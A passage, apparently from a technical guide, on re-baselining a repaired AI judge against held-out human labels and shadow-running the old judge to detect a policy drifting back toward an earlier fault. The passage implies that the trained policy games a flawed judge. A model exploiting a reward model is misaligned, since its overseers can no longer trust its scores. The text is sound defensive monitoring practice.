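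The team also has to measure a new baseline for the repaired judge's agreement with humans, using human-labeled outputs that were not used in the repair. The old judge's agreement on the same outputs shows how much of the change is due to the repair. If rater drift caused the fall, all of these labels must follow the standard the team has now chosen.

A new baseline also requires new tests, so the team should reserve part of its original false-alarm budget for the rounds after a repair. It is worth running the old judge on a small sample for a few more rounds, without using its scores in training. If those scores start rising again while the repaired judge's stay level, people should read the outputs the old judge rates highest, because the policy may be returning to the old fault.
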